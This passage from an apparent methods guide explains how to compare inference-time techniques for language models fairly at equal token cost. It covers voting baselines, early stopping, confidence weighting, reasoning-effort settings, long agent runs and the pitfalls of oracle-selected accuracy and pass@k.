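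A user can achieve an interpolated point, such as 8.6 votes per question, by taking twelve votes on a random 14% of questions and eight on the rest. This procedure has exactly the interpolated token cost and, on average, the interpolated accuracy.

The points on the voting curve must be close together because the curve bends. One vote scored 70.1% at 297 tokens, and sixteen scored 80.9% at 4,749. A straight line between those two points would put voting at 75.5% at debate's token budget, making debate appear only 1.5 points worse. Even with closely spaced points, a straight line usually runs slightly below the true curve, which favours the method under test.

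It is better to leave N = 2 out of the baseline and interpolate between N = 1 and N = 3. When two votes disagree, the random tie-break picks one of them, so two votes are exactly as accurate as one but use twice as many tokens. A better baseline with the same number of tokens gives one vote to half the questions and three votes to the other half. If every question has two possible answers and each vote is correct with probability p = 0.6, this split scores 62.4%, compared with 60% for two votes on every question.

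At N = K there is only one possible draw, so that point is noisier than the ones before it, and it is safer to collect a somewhat larger pool than the budget requires. Otherwise, random draws add little error. When Mirzaei repeated the analysis with a different random seed, no estimated difference moved by more than 0.36 points. Gui and colleagues remove this error with an algorithm that uses the count of each answer to compute the average over all possible draws.

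Calculating voting accuracy requires a log that stores the answers themselves. Many logs record only whether each attempt was right, which is enough for oracle accuracy but not for voting, because it does not show which wrong answers agree. With nine votes on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gui and colleagues found that right-or-wrong labels alone narrowed voting accuracy only to a range 16 to 33 points wide, depending on the model. Adding the number of invalid answers and the number of options reduced the width to between 8 and 14 points.

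### Why a shared cap is not enough

Setting the same token limit for every method, as Wang and colleagues did in their 2024 study, is easier than matching the methods by measured token use, but it does not make them use the same number of tokens.

By Mirzaei's figures, under a limit of 16 calls, voting would use all 16 and debate only nine. Voting would then win by 6.9 points instead of 5.2, and the extra 1.7 points would come only from its higher token use. A call limit distorts the comparison more for methods that use few tokens. Reflexion never retried on this model, so it used only 323 tokens, and it scored 74.0%, the same as debate. It would lose to sixteen votes by 6.9 points, but voting at 323 tokens scores 70.1%, which puts Reflexion 3.9 points ahead (95% interval −1.2 to +8.9).

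Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by plotting accuracy against tokens up to the ceiling. Readers can then compare two strategies at any token count in that range, which a table of scores at the ceiling does not allow.

### What makes the baseline too weak or too strong

The most common way to weaken the baseline is to give it a worse prompt. If the tested method comes with careful instructions or worked examples, the voting baseline should have them too, where they make sense without the rest of the method. Otherwise, a gain from the better prompt will look like a gain from the method's procedure.

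Temperature can bias the result in either direction. Voting needs a temperature above zero, but many single-answer methods use greedy decoding. Mirzaei compared one greedy chain with one sampled at 0.7. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the greedy chain was 5.7 points better (95% interval 0.5 to 11.0), and in the other five settings the difference was between −1.5 and +3.2 points. A self-refinement method that starts from a greedy draft may therefore begin with an advantage unrelated to refinement. If the temperature is too low, the sampled chains hardly differ, so voting adds little. Reporting both the greedy score and the score at N = 1 makes these effects visible.

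A limit on output length tends to make voting look too strong. Mirzaei allowed 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off many long solutions on MATH-500 before they reached an answer. Methods that rely on a single solution lost 10% or more of their answers, while methods that sample several lost well under 1% because only some of the samples have to finish. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method had answered, some differences between methods changed by about five points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, best-of-N went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead. Those questions are easier than average, so neither figure is clearly the right one. The best remedy is to set the limit high enough that it rarely cuts off a solution.

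Technical failures can have the same effect without anyone noticing. In an early run of the same study, 151 best-of-N requests failed, mostly on hard problems, because the long judging prompt exceeded the server's limit. A single chain scored 67.9% on the 78 MATH-500 questions that remained, compared with 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei repeated the failed runs, but dropping them would have given best-of-N a much easier test than the other methods.

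The program that extracts answers also matters, because it determines which answers count as the same. Gui and colleagues graded one set of MATH-500 outputs with a full mathematical parser and with a simpler rule that read only the last boxed expression. The simpler rule found no usable answer in 36.5% of outputs and lowered voting accuracy from 54.9% to 37.4%. Voting should exclude outputs with no usable answer. Counting them all as the same wrong answer changed accuracy by up to 49 points on data where they made up 23% of outputs.

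Tuning only one method is harder to detect. An experimenter who tries ten versions of a debate prompt on the test questions and reports the best has used the correct answers to improve debate, but has tried voting only once. Mirzaei avoided this by fixing every setting in advance. Another option is to tune both methods with similar effort on questions outside the test set. The same applies to N, the number of votes in the baseline. If voting accuracy peaks at six votes and then declines, choosing six because it scored best on the test set gives voting an unfair advantage.

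### Stopping once the answers agree

Plain self-consistency samples the same number of answers for every question, even when the first few all agree. Early-stopping versions skip the remaining samples in such cases. The simplest, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC), stops when all the answers in a recent window agree, according to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026).

Adaptive-Consistency (ASC) instead estimates how likely the current leader is to stay ahead. If the two most common answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, it models the leader's underlying share of votes between the two with a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and it stops sampling once the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a threshold. If all v₁ votes match, this probability is 1 − 1/2^(v₁ + 1). With a threshold of 95%, three matching votes are not enough (93.8%) but four are (96.9%). If one vote disagrees, the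 leader needs six votes (96.5%), for seven samples in total.

*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings against a fixed 16 votes. On the easy GSM8K questions, ESC cut the cost by 45–67% for four small models. On the much harder Omni-Math benchmark, it saved 4–24%, because sampled answers to hard questions rarely agree early. Accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the full vote. The paper's own method, ReASC, gives confident answers more weight and sometimes accepts a single answer. It saved up to 71% on GSM8K, but lost 1.4 points of accuracy in one setting on MATH-500.

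The BARS rule of Liu and colleagues leaves a question unanswered when the remaining budget seems too small to settle the vote. On GSM8K, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than voting over a fixed eight samples, but it left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. Its accuracy on the questions it answers therefore can't be compared with the accuracy of voting on all of them.

Early stopping is nearly as accurate as a fixed vote and uses fewer tokens, so it makes a stronger baseline. It is the natural comparison for any method that also varies its token use by question, such as one with retries. An evaluator can test it with the stored pool alone by shuffling each question's chains, revealing them one at a time until the rule stops, recording the answer and the tokens used so far, and averaging over many shuffles. Early stopping is slower to run, however, because these rules generate answers in successive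 batches and so lose some of the parallelism that makes voting fast, as *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) points out.

The agreement must come from separate attempts. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested stopping a single chain of thought when three consecutive interim answers, taken at intervals, matched with high confidence. Only 50.5% of those answers were correct, compared with 90.7% when the same chains ran to the end. Interim answers from one chain share its earlier reasoning, including any mistakes. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) makes the attempts more different by using one solution in words and one written as a program, and can stop if the two agree.

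### Weighting votes by confidence

Another way to improve on plain voting is to give some votes more weight. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, did this with the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They define the confidence at one position as

C = −(1/k) · Σ log p_j, summed over the k most likely tokens.

C is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms. Each chain's weight is the average of C over part or all of the chain, and the answer with the largest total weight is selected.

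DeepConf can also discard chains with low confidence. One version does so after all chains are complete. The other generates 16 full chains, uses them to set a confidence threshold, then cuts off any later chain whose average confidence over 2,048 tokens falls below it. The largest saving was 84.7% of the tokens used by a 512-chain majority vote.

Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT25, a set of competition problems, from 69.6% to 83.9%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%. Keeping every chain and weighting it by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The larger gains therefore came from filtering, but which filter works depends on the model and the task.

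A method that uses 84.7% fewer tokens than a 512-chain vote should also be compared with a plain vote over about 78 average-length chains, which uses the same number of tokens. That smaller vote may score just as well if accuracy has already stopped improving by 78 chains. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) ran this kind of comparison using a small reasoning model, with 16 chains on each of 500 maths problems. Stopping chains early did not beat sampling fewer chains with the same total number of tokens.

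Mallappa also found a likely reason, which is that longer chains are more often wrong and tend to have a lower minimum confidence. Given one correct and one incorrect chain for the same MATH-500 problem, DeepConf's score ranked the correct one higher 58.5% of the time, while choosing the shorter chain picked the correct one 71.5% of the time. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. The model was small, though, and many of its chains were shorter than DeepConf's 2,048-token window, so the method may still help on harder problems with longer chains.

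Althoubi tested confidence weighting more broadly, in 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model with eight votes each. Weighting was not significantly better than plain voting in any of them after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. The study did not test filtering.

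A confidence score seems safer for weighting votes than for picking a single winner. Using the same 256 chains per question, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports 79.6% accuracy when votes are weighted by confidence rank and 73.9% when the most confident answer is returned. Scores from token probabilities require no extra tokens, but some vendors don't provide those probabilities. Scores from a second model require an extra call for every candidate. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) reduced total token use by 47% compared with an earlier method of this kind by grouping similar chains before scoring them.

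Plain voting is therefore the right main baseline for most comparisons. If the tested method adapts how many tokens it uses, early-stopping voting is the right second baseline. The evidence for confidence weighting is too mixed to justify requiring it.

### When answers cannot be counted

Voting can't be used for essays and other open-ended writing, so sampling more drafts helps only if there is another way to choose among them. Picking one of eight drafts at random uses eight times as many tokens as writing a single draft, and the result is no better on average.

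The closest replacement for voting is best-of-N with a simple judging prompt, using as many drafts as the budget allows after subtracting the judge's tokens. If the tested method already includes a judge, the baseline should use the same one. A different judge should give the final grade, such as people who do not know which method wrote which text, because a judge that both selects and grades will favour its own choices. The comparison should also include a single draft, since a weak judge may choose no better than chance. It should also include one answer from a larger model or at higher reasoning effort, if that fits the budget.

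Some long outputs can be put to a vote one part at a time. Each step of a plan for operating a website is a short action, such as clicking a particular button, so a program can count the actions proposed at each step. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) compared this kind of vote with a judge model that reads the candidates and chooses one. The judge did better on average. It helped most when the candidates disagreed, but it sometimes overrode a correct choice when they agreed. Voting first and calling the judge only on steps where the candidates disagree would avoid many of those errors and use fewer tokens.

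*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) describes soft self-consistency, a variant that gives partial credit to answers that are similar but not identical. This can work for short commands or structured plans, but it is less convincing for essays, where the draft most similar to the others may just be the most ordinary.

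## Prompt wording, reasoning effort and model choice as alternatives

Instead of voting, the same budget could go toward a longer prompt, more reasoning before a single answer, a stronger model, or a longer run on a task that takes many steps. These options are also simple and don't require combining answers, so they are worth trying before a debate or a critique loop. They also belong in the comparison as baselines, because a method that beats voting at equal cost is still a poor choice if raising the reasoning effort by one level gives the same accuracy at a lower cost.

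This applies mainly to buyers, who can change the model, the effort setting and the prompt. A test of whether debate itself has any effect must keep all three fixed.

### What a longer prompt costs

Instructions and worked examples add input tokens. At the prices used earlier ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), a call with a 400-token question and a 300-token solution costs $0.0038. A 100-token instruction adds $0.0002, or about 5%. Eight worked examples of 250 tokens each add $0.0040, which slightly more than doubles the cost. If the provider caches the examples and charges a tenth of the normal price for them, they add $0.0004, or 11%. The discount applies only if the examples come before the question and stay the same from call to call. A system that picks different examples for each question loses most of it.

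A request to think step by step adds about ten tokens to the prompt, which cost almost nothing, but the longer reply is more expensive. If the reply grows from a bare 20-token answer to 300 tokens of reasoning and answer, the cost of the call nearly quadruples, from $0.0010 to $0.0038.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, so asking adds much less. The request can still lengthen the visible answer, and the user pays for the extra tokens. To test whether it helps, one can run the same questions with and without it, at the same effort setting, and compare accuracy, total output tokens and elapsed time. Many prompts include the request only because someone wrote them for an older model.

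Multi-call methods multiply the cost of a long prompt. Eight votes with uncached worked examples cost $0.0624, which would also buy sixteen votes without them. The examples are probably the better way to spend the money if they help the model on questions it usually gets wrong, since extra votes can't fix those, but the extra votes may be better if the examples mostly improve the format of the answers.

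In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested how far an agent's prompt could shrink without losing accuracy. They used HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, and counted a question as correct if the agent retrieved every Wikipedia document it needed. DSPy, a framework that builds and tunes prompts automatically, put up to eight worked examples in each prompt, regardless of how many tokens they added. Kapoor and colleagues changed the tuning to search for both high accuracy and short examples. They used 50 training questions to collect candidate examples and another 50 to compare settings. The search varied the number and choice of examples, the temperature of each step, and whether the prompt explained how to format a search query.

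On 200 other questions, the jointly tuned agent cost 53% less to run than DSPy's default versions with GPT-3.5 and 41% less with Llama-3-70B, at about the same accuracy. Tuning it cost more, but its total cost was lower after 1,350 tasks. For GPT-3.5, the extra cost of tuning was therefore at most that of about 700 runs of the default agent (0.53 × 1,350).

Both models are long out of date, and the percentages would be different now. Caching in particular makes worked examples cheaper, so removing them saves less. The experiment also measured retrieval, and an agent that finds the right documents can still give the wrong answer. But the saving was large and the search was simple, which suggests that many prompts contain text that nobody has checked is worth paying for. (The paper's better-known experiment, on the coding benchmark HumanEval, is about retries.)

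### What more reasoning effort buys

Several current models let the user choose how much hidden reasoning they do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra, has five settings. On its page *GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the model's results at each setting on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

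| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (the default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Artificial Analysis reports that the average cost per task was $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max, 4.4 times as much. Going from low to medium gained by far the most points per output token, adding nine points for 7.9 million tokens. Going from high to max added two points for 28.7 million.

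Sampling could hardly compete with the step from low to medium effort. Medium effort used 1.8 times as many output tokens as low effort, so two low-effort answers would have used more, and a vote over two answers is no more accurate than a single answer. The choice is much less clear at the top of the range. One max-effort answer used about as many output tokens as three medium-effort answers, which could run at the same time and finish in roughly a third of the time. On tasks where answers can be counted, a vote over three medium-effort answers might well match the max setting. The index covers only single runs and can't settle this, so the vote is worth testing before choosing the max setting.

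The curve of score against output tokens bends sharply, so interpolation has to use neighbouring effort settings, as it does for votes. Running half the tasks at low effort and half at max would use 32.3 million output tokens and score about 50, whereas xhigh scored 55 with the same number of tokens.

Output tokens account for only part of the cost of work like this. At max effort, the model processed 1.68 billion input tokens and generated 54.3 million output tokens, a ratio of 31 to 1. At list prices, the output cost $2,715. The input would have cost another $1,680 even if all of it had come from the cache at a 90% discount. The input cost probably explains why the total cost rose only 4.4-fold between low and max effort while output rose 5.3-fold.

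Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows the same diminishing returns when cost is measured in dollars. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports results on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks that ranks models by Elo rating. The model scored 1606 at high effort, 1693 at xhigh and 1720 at max. The cost per task was $10.41, $14.26 and $17.79, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Moving from high to xhigh therefore added 87 points for $3.85 per task, while moving from xhigh to max added only 27 points for $3.53. On the usual Elo scale, work done at xhigh should beat work done at high in about 62% of comparisons, and max should beat xhigh in about 54%.

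Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at two reasoning effort settings on an older version of its Intelligence Index. The model scored 65 at xhigh, for $2.72 a task, and 66 at max, for $3.76. Max cost 38% more, and the one-point difference in rounded scores could easily be noise.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the default reasoning effort as medium for GPT-6 Astra and high for Opus 5, so a script that doesn't set it gives Opus 5 more room to reason. Comparisons of multi-call methods should also account for effort. For example, a nine-call debate at low effort should be compared with a single call at high or max effort, as well as with nine calls at low effort.

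### When more tokens do not help

A higher token count is a poor guide to quality when it comes from a different model or a harder question. In the 2025 Microsoft study *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues ran nine models on eight kinds of problem, including maths, calendar planning and mazes. They counted both visible and hidden output tokens. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, DeepSeek R1 averaged 56.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58.7%, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

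They also found that higher token use sometimes went with lower accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every reasoning model used more tokens on chemistry and biology than on physics but did worse in both. On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of points), token use stopped rising at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy kept falling. In calendar planning, the models kept using more tokens as the problems got harder, and accuracy held up better.

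These patterns don't show that longer reasoning makes a model worse. Hard questions lead to both long answers and wrong ones, so the two would go together even if every extra token helped. A fair test has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions. The effort settings above do this, and so does an experiment in *Think Deep, Think Fast*, the 2025 comparison of voting with more elaborate methods. Wang and colleagues stopped reasoning models partway through and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell considerably, and with extreme cuts the reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models.

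More reasoning usually helps a single model on a fixed set of questions, up to a point. But the Microsoft results suggest that reasoning length is a poor basis for choosing between models or judging how careful an answer is.

### A stronger model or more samples

A multi-call method always costs more than one call to the same model, but changing the model can raise quality and lower the cost at once. In the AA-Briefcase test, the older Claude Fable 5 scored 1574 at $22.30 a task, and Opus 5 at high effort scored slightly higher for less than half the price.

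The most expensive option can lead by a wide margin. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index at max effort, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at about a quarter of the cost. Lowering the effort may not be a good way to make such an expensive model affordable. According to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), the model is worth using only at high effort and is less efficient at medium and low. Each model needs its own cost-accuracy curve, because a cheaper model at high effort may beat a better one at low effort.

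The choice between a stronger model and more samples from a weaker one depends largely on where the weaker model's accuracy levels off as votes are added. That level is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, although a small number of votes can score slightly above it. In the earlier example, the share is 80%, and accuracy peaks at 80.5% with five votes. No number of votes would match a stronger model that gets 85% right in one call. But if the stronger model gets 79% right and costs ten times as much per call, five votes from the weaker model are more accurate at half the price. A small pool of stored answers is enough to estimate the level roughly before paying for a larger test.

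The evidence suggests that models without reasoning training often level off below reasoning models, even as the token budget grows. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The two are the same size, so a token takes about the same amount of computation in both. Voting, revision and the other methods improved the original model, but it stayed well behind the reasoning version even with a very large budget. The original was among the best options only with very small budgets, because the reasoning version needs many tokens before it answers at all.

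The comparison leaves out the cost of that extra training, which DeepSeek paid. This is fair for a user who can download either model for free, but a company that had to train its own reasoning model would need to count the training as a setup cost.

Sampling looks better in the Microsoft study by Balachandran and colleagues, but their result relies on a perfect check that knows the correct answer. They called GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, up to 256 times per problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. Its score rose from 42% to 95% on easy travelling salesman problems, close to that of the reasoning model o1, but barely improved on hard ones.

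With five calls and the same perfect check, GPT-4o rose from 48.1% to 74.2% on GPQA, close to the best reasoning model's one-call average of 77.7%. GPQA's four-option format weakens this evidence, because five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. On 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which guessing rarely works, the same method raised GPT-4o from 13.0% to 35.1%, while the best reasoning model averaged 96.1% with one call.

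### Letting a single run go on for longer

Some tasks take an agent hundreds of steps, and the simplest way to use a bigger budget on them is to let the agent run longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the longer runs add. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

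McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of Anthropic's Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. These were Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level maths), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (hard questions from many academic fields). They also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with a partly different set of models. One has 71 hacking puzzles and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and has a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

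Every model in the main experiment used the same simple agent program. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the older parts with a summary the model wrote, so the run could continue beyond the model's context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

Each model did ten runs of every task. In five of them, the program told the model whether each answer was correct, or gave a partial score on HealthBench, and stopped at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Runs in both sets got credit if any submission was correct, so even the scores without feedback relied on knowing the correct answers to choose among submissions.

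The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the study's own ceiling.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget | Ceiling in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
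| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The spread in the gains on FrontierMath and HLE was nearly as large as the gains. With only 12 FrontierMath problems, 11.7 points is 1.4 problems. The HLE figure is probably a little too high, because the published limit covers only output tokens, while the study counted input tokens as well.

Part of the benefit came from letting the model answer again. Across the five benchmarks, the gain from the first submission to the best one ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on HLE. Feedback made the largest difference on HLE, where scores rose 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they rose 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

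A user has to pick one of those submissions without the answer key. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer of each run without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution. A longer run is therefore a safer choice for software work than for medical advice, unless there is a reliable way to choose among the submissions.

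Runs also don't always use all of a large token budget. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model repeated itself. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, 34.5%, used the whole budget.

### One long run or several short ones

Several independent runs can also share the same total budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that could use up to the full budget with ten runs that could each use up to a tenth of it, and counted the ten as successful if at least one succeeded.

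| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

(For HealthBench, which gives partial marks, a success here means scoring above the median.)

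On the software and maths tasks, ten short runs beat one long run only near the top of the token budget range, because at smaller budgets each short run ended before the agent had made useful progress. HLE questions need much less work per attempt, so starting afresh helps at smaller budgets. Newer models gained less from several runs, and on FrontierMath the three newest models tested did better with a single long run.

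The large gains on HLE and HealthBench are the hardest for a user to obtain, because the ten-run figures are oracle accuracy and users have no test to show which of ten attempts at a medical or obscure factual question is right. Software has tests, but the advantage there was only 3 to 6 points. On HLE, the realistic alternative to one long run is voting over ten short runs, which the study did not measure.

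### Why small budgets can understate a model

McFadyen and colleagues argue that a score at one small budget often measures the token limit instead of the model. A failed run may mean that the model couldn't do the task, or only that it ran out of tokens. Measuring accuracy across a range of budgets helps to tell these apart, because if accuracy is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound. All six models were still improving at the largest budget on Terminal-Bench, and so were all ten on the hacking puzzles.

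They add that the problem gets worse as models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept gaining from larger budgets. Newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably, but their token savings were less consistent. A test with a small fixed token limit can therefore miss much of the difference between generations. Readers often can't tell whether this has happened, because 42 of the 61 published sources the team checked gave no token limit.

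The argument holds much better for some benchmarks than for others. On three of the five benchmarks, typical budgets already captured nearly all of the available gain. The team used one simple agent program, so a curve that was flat in these tests could still rise with better tools. Scoring that gives credit if any submission is correct also makes long runs look more useful than they would be to someone who needs one answer.

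A flat curve can also have opposite causes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the attack.

### When the ceiling matters more than value for money

Spending more on a task makes sense as long as

(increase in the chance of success) × (value of a success) > extra cost.

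Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra's price at $7.70 per million tokens for a typical mix of cached input, fresh input and output. At that price, if every FrontierMath run used its full allowance, the nine million extra tokens would cost about $69 per problem. With a gain of 11.7 points, that is about $590 for each additional problem solved. On SWE-Bench Pro, 14 million extra tokens would cost about $108 per task, and with a gain of 0.27 points, that is about $40,000 for each additional task solved. These estimates are rough because the gains come from other models, and the real costs would be lower because many runs stop early. But the difference between the two benchmarks is so large that each additional solution would probably still cost much less on FrontierMath.

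A company that answers thousands of routine questions a day needs to know the accuracy at a budget it can afford. The score at ten million tokens is of little use to it, because one more correct answer is rarely worth hundreds of dollars. A mathematician who needs one particular proof might gladly pay that much, especially if a program can check the result, because one success is enough and failed attempts do no harm beyond their cost.

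Safety testing is the clearest case for measuring the best performance a model can reach. A low score at a small budget is falsely reassuring about whether a model could break into a company's network, because a well-funded attacker would pay for more tokens. Results at small budgets also matter because they show what people with little money could do. Evaluators therefore need results across the whole range of budgets, with the same rules for feedback and resubmission at each one.

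## Results that use the correct answers to select

Like the ten-run scores in the last section, many published gains from inference-time methods depend on the answer key. Some papers mention this only in passing.

### Two uses of the answer key

Oracle selection can mean counting a question as solved if any of k attempts is right, or retrying up to k times and stopping at the first right answer. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, both procedures solve the question with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, because both fail only when all k attempts are wrong.

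Stopping on the correct answer also lowers the method's measured token use. The loop makes (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p attempts on average. With p = 0.25 and a cap of k = 8, it succeeds 90% of the time and makes an average of 3.6 attempts. Without the answer key, a user would have to run all eight attempts or use some other check after each one. The reported results therefore overstate accuracy and understate token use.

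A loop that stops on the correct answer can never replace it with a wrong one, so accuracy never falls as rounds are added. Seeing this pattern in a paper's results is a reason to check what decides when the loop stops.

### When the oracle is real

Some tasks have a check that users can run too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof. It never accepts a wrong proof, and if it rejects a good one, the model can try again. Of the 20 papers in their survey that use verifiers, eight had a true oracle, which was always a proof checker. The other 12 used checks that can accept wrong answers, such as unit tests or a model acting as judge.

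A check is generally realistic if the user could run it on a new question that nobody has answered yet. A developer who has already written tests for a new function can run them on every attempt. But the hidden tests that grade a coding benchmark are part of the answer key, and someone using autocomplete usually has no tests. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic for code execution, formal proofs and tool outputs that can be checked, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

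With a real oracle, oracle accuracy is also selected accuracy, and the only addition to the bill is the cost of running the check.

### Estimating pass@k

Papers on code generation usually call oracle accuracy pass@k. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k answers per question and see whether any is right, but the result varies a lot from one draw to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger pool of n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

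pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all questions.

The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the pool without replacement are all wrong. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and k = 8, there are C(12, 8) = 495 ways to draw eight wrong answers and C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to draw any eight, so the estimate is 1 − 495 / 12,870 ≈ 96%.

Putting the observed success rate of 4/16 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 90%. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, because it allows the same wrong answer to be drawn from the pool twice. The pool formula is right on average, but it can be well off for a single question. If the model's true success rate is 25%, the true pass@8 is 90%, while pools with 3, 4 and 5 correct answers out of 16 give estimates of 90%, 96% and 99%.

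*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says the formula requires answers drawn independently from the same prompt, and an n that is reasonably large compared with k. A pool of 16 answers is too small to estimate pass@16 well, since the estimate for each question is then either 0% or 100%. Retries prompted with earlier failures are not independent, so it is better to report the share of those questions solved by attempt k.

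The 96% is a poor guide to the accuracy a user would get from the same 16 answers. One answer picked at random is right 25% of the time. A vote over eight of the answers is right 75% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all different, but only 2% of the time if they are all the same.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared selecting samples with and without the tests on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using an early coding model called Codex-S. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. When it generated 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. This method needs no extra model calls, but it gained only 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points that a perfect selector would have added.

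Tuning for pass@k can also make single answers worse. For a smaller model in the same study, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps when only one of a hundred has to be correct, but a user who receives a single answer may prefer the lower setting.

### What guessing can achieve

Oracle accuracy rises even if the attempts contain no reasoning. On a question with m options, k random guesses include the right one with probability

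1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90% chance of being right at least once in eight guesses. If it can rule out two of the options and guesses between the others, the chance rises to 99.6%. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam before letting models resubmit answers.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. It recommends values between 2 and 32. No single limit suits every benchmark, because the chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of possible answers. With 32 blind guesses, at least one is almost certain to be right on a four-option question, but the chance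 is only about 3% on an AIME problem, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Reports of oracle accuracy on questions with few possible answers should also give the guessing rate.

### Correct plans that voting did not return

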